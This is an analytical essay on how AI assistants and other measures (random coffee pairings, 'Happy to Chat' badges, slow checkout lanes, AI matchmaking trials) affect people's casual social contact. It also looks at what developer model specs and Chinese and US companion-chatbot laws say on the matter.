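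Making conversations with an assistant visible to colleagues also exposes the people who ask the questions. *The Future of Work is Blended, Not Hybrid* (Constantinides, Verma et al., 2025) points out that colleagues may think less of someone who relies on ChatGPT. A new employee might stop asking basic questions, or ask them on a private phone. If managers can read the channel too, it becomes a record of what each person doesn't know. Workers could instead choose which conversations to share, and the employer could promise not to use them in appraisals.

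To test this, an employer could give shared channels to a random half of its teams and private assistants to the rest. It would then count questions between colleagues over several months, including those asked in person, and check whether junior staff asked fewer questions overall.

### What developers' own rules cover

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, which is close to an informed preference. In one of its examples, a person relies on Claude for emotional support, and Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

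This standard is harder to apply to errands. A user would probably endorse asking Claude about beans, and each of the next thousand questions too, but might regret that over three years those questions had replaced most of their calls to an aunt. A model that judges one request at a time would not detect this cumulative effect.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Two of the Model Spec's five values are relevant here. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care as including attention to the circumstances of those affected.

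The definition of agency could support either helping a shy user phone a garage or making the call for a user who has chosen not to. The definition of care could extend to the neighbour whose call a filter rejects. Neither mentions the contact people lose when an assistant runs their errands. OpenAI's principles for teenagers come closer, because they include encouraging offline relationships, according to TechYes' *OpenAI outlines how it wants ChatGPT to talk to teens*. But that principle concerns where teenagers find support and does not cover errands such as booking a haircut.

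Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Whether to mention the aunt is a difficult case, though a minor one, since a user could find the suggestion thoughtful or irritating. A developer could add a worked example with almost no effort, then run thousands of everyday requests through the model, count how often it suggested a person, and ask users whether they welcomed the suggestion.

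### AI systems that arrange meetings

Some developers go further and build AI that brings strangers together. *Cognibit* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system and reports on a trial of an earlier version. Each user has a "digital twin", a chatbot that imitates them and talks to other users' twins to estimate who would get on. A game on a map of the city then gives people a reason to go to the same places, where they fight virtual monsters together. Users also have a companion chatbot in a pendant.

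Twenty adults in one city received $200 each to use the system for two weeks, though four never engaged with it. Players finished 31 of the 47 battles they started and kept interacting after 19 of those. Eight participants had 18 meetings that lasted more than five minutes outside the game. Location data confirmed 11 of these meetings, and the other seven are known only from participants' reports. Six of the 18 had negative outcomes.

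With so few meetings, the true share of bad ones could plausibly be from 16% to 56%. Three-quarters of the participants came from support groups for anxiety, and they may have found meetings harder than most people would. The researchers did not track whether any of the relationships lasted.

The system also took a lot of time. Participants cut their use of other dating and social apps from 97 to 14 minutes a day, but their total time on such platforms rose to 141 minutes. If 97 minutes was the total beforehand, the 20 participants together spent about 205 extra hours, or 11 hours per meeting. Some of that time was exercise, since people walked 4.2 kilometres a day, up from 2.8. Their loneliness may not have changed, and the trial had no comparison group.

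The game also made people's movements predictable, which led to an incident that Ye and colleagues call "stalking-adjacent". The system recorded locations only to the nearest 100 metres, but this does little to protect someone who visits the same square every evening. An assistant that arranges encounters needs information about where its users will be, and other users can learn some of it from the encounters. Meetings in staffed places such as libraries would reduce the danger but not remove it.

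It is also unclear whether the twins are useful. In a separate test, another AI model rated matches on a scale from 1 to 5, giving random matches 2.21, matches from a simple scoring formula 2.82, and matches chosen with the help of twins 3.08. The candidates were profiles from a research dataset, and none of the people met. Predicting how two real people will get on is much harder, as the speed-dating studies showed.

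Ye and colleagues acknowledge that random matches might lead to just as many meetings as the system's matches, and they propose a randomised trial with at least 30 users. A trial of 30 would be too small to compare the quality of the meetings. Detecting a fall in bad meetings from one in three to one in six would take about 100 meetings of each kind, or more than 200 users for two weeks at the rate in the first trial. The trial should also include people who get no matches, to show whether the system adds to users' contact or only replaces other meetings.

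A common complaint is that a meeting is no longer a chance one if someone has arranged it. Ye and colleagues refer to a "forced-serendipity paradox". But a meeting need not be accidental to do some good. The students who texted a randomly chosen classmate became less lonely, although researchers had arranged everything. Still, part of the charm of talking to a seatmate is that neither person expects anything, and two people who know that software has selected them may feel they are being assessed, as on a date. An organiser can avoid some of this by arranging only the place and time, for example by putting one long table in a canteen, and letting people decide whether to talk.

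### Random coffee at work

Some employers use software that pairs colleagues at random every few weeks and invites them to have coffee. In a position paper, Constantinides and colleagues ask how workplaces can preserve chance collaboration when AI "schedules, suggests, and filters interactions", but leave the question open. Random pairing is one possible answer. It is designed to ignore what an efficient scheduler would consider, such as whether two people have any reason to meet.

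The arranged sessions for scientists at Harvard suggest that one meeting can lead to joint work, though rarely. In an invented example, a firm of 200 people pairs everyone for a half-hour coffee every two weeks, so each employee has 26 coffees a year. If an employee already knows 40 colleagues, about 21 of those coffees are with someone new. If one in ten of these leads to a lasting acquaintance, each employee gains about two a year, and the firm spends roughly 12 working hours on each lasting acquaintance.

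The coffee takes up the firm's time only if it happens during working hours and workloads allow for it. Otherwise employees give up their own time, which is harder for a father who has to collect a child at five than for a single colleague. An invitation from management is also hard to refuse, even if it is officially optional. Firms should let people leave the scheme without giving a reason and should not keep a record of who did.

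People who sign up are probably more sociable to begin with, so comparing them with everyone else would overstate the scheme's effect. For a better test, the firm could admit a random half of those who want to join and compare them with the other half. After three months, it could check whether paired colleagues contact each other more than similar pairs who never had coffee. It should also ask how many people each employee talks to in total, because a new acquaintance may replace an old one.

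### Badges for people who want to talk

Most of these measures help only people who have an AI assistant or an employer. But anyone can wear the "Happy to Chat" badge, which has those words and a smiling face on it. People often doubt that others want to talk, and the badge shows that the wearer does.

Yen, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *The Nudge Effect of “Happy to Chat” Badges*, tested it with 1,738 adults in England. Each participant saw one AI-generated picture of a stranger in a high street. The stranger was a man or a woman, middle-aged or older, and wore the full badge, a badge with only the smile, or no badge. Participants then imagined seeing this person in a bright, safe shopping centre when they had time to spare. They answered on scales from 1 to 5:

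| Question | "Happy to Chat" badge | Smile only | No badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person look friendly? | 3.90 | 3.86 | 3.78 |
| Does the person look trustworthy? | 3.57 | 3.49 | 3.45 |
| Is the person interested in a chat? | 3.84 | 3.50 | 3.44 |
| Would you smile, make eye contact or nod? | 3.73 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| Would you chat with a middle-aged stranger? | 2.72 | 2.71 | 2.59 |
| Would you chat with an older stranger? | 2.99 | 2.89 | 3.09 |

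The full badge made a statistically significant difference to the first four answers. It raised ratings of the wearer's interest by about half a standard deviation, but it did not significantly change people's own willingness to chat. This suggests that correcting people's doubts about others is not enough. The London commuters were not very interested in talking themselves, and a badge on someone else doesn't change that or help them know what to say.

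The experiment has limits. Participants looked at pictures of strangers rather than standing next to them, and the strangers were all white. People are also poor judges of whether they will talk to a stranger. A badge might work better in practice, because the wearer can speak first and others may be less surprised to be spoken to. But a wearer also attracts people they would rather avoid, such as salespeople and harassers, and may feel foolish if nobody comes over.

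For a fair test, researchers could give volunteers a badge to wear on randomly chosen days and have observers count their conversations. They should also ask the people the volunteers spoke to whether they enjoyed the conversation. Even if the badge led only to more smiles and nods, it might still be worth using, because it costs little and greetings seem to improve people's mood slightly.

### Slow checkout lanes

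Some supermarkets, including the Dutch chain Jumbo, have opened checkout lanes for customers who want to chat. Like the badge, the lane shows that both people are willing to talk, but it also gives them something to do and an obvious end to the conversation. Nobody has to approach anyone, and regular customers may see the same cashier every week.

Suppose a cashier costs the shop €18 an hour and normally serves 30 customers in that time, but only 20 in the slow lane. Each customer in the slow lane then costs the shop 90 cents to serve instead of 60. The extra 30 cents is a modest price for a conversation, though a self-service checkout costs even less than a regular lane. Cashiers in the slow lane have to be pleasant for hours to whoever turns up and cannot walk away, so the shop should staff it with people who want the job.

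A slow lane's popularity doesn't prove that it adds contact, because the customers who choose it may have chatted in the ordinary lane before. A chain could open slow lanes in a random selection of its shops and compare how much regular customers of shops with and without them talk to people. The comparison should include customers who stop coming because they now have their groceries delivered. A slow lane can't help them unless something brings them back to the shop, but an assistant could mention the lane to users who have said they want more company.

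### Laws on companions and assistants

China's measures on human-like AI services seem as though they might apply. Five government agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must not design these services to replace real social interaction, and must avoid pandering to users in ways that cause dependence and damage their relationships. Providers that refuse to correct a breach face fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or twice that if someone's life or health suffers, and the authorities can shut the service down.

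The measures cover AI that imitates a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. When the draft appeared, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the draft's effect would depend on whether it covered only companion chatbots or virtually all chatbots. The final version excludes customer service, question answering and work assistants unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. An assistant that only books plumbers and answers questions therefore falls outside the rule.

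The boundary is less clear for an assistant with a name, a personality and a memory of its user's troubles. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) argue that the measures need sharper definitions and propose combining a general definition with a list of examples. Quartz (2026) reported that Doubao, the most widely used chatbot in China, planned to remove its custom character feature when the rules took effect, and that Alibaba's Qwen had issued a similar notice. These changes to general chatbots affect their companion features but not their practical uses.

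Even an assistant covered by the measures would probably comply while removing a good deal of contact. Article 10 forbids providers to make replacing social interaction a goal of the service, according to a Japanese law firm's translation (シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). A company whose assistant delivers prescriptions has no such goal. Its customers lose the chat with the pharmacist as a side effect, and the article does not mention side effects.

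American state laws on companion chatbots do even less to preserve unplanned contact. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares laws in New York and California with the Chinese draft. According to the paper, American law lets users decide what relationship they have with an AI and intervenes only to prevent extreme harm such as suicide and self-harm, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their relationships with other people. The American approach is less paternalistic, but it does not address a slow loss of acquaintances. Neither country's rules cover incidental contact lost through practical assistants.

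A ban on assistants that reduce contact would be hard to justify. Regulators would have to decide how many conversations a person ought to have, and users would lose time and the freedom to avoid people. These assistants also probably do little harm to the average user. A lighter rule could require the largest providers to test new features on a random share of users and publish how the features affect the number of people those users talk to. This would cost the companies little, though users would have to agree to answer questions about their day.

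Governments could also require pharmacies and other essential services to keep a staffed counter and a phone line that a person answers. This would help people who don't use assistants or can't manage an app. Businesses would pass the cost on to their customers or to taxpayers, including those who never visit the counter. If a government introduced the requirement in some districts a year before others, researchers could compare how often older residents talked to anyone outside their home and how many used the counter.
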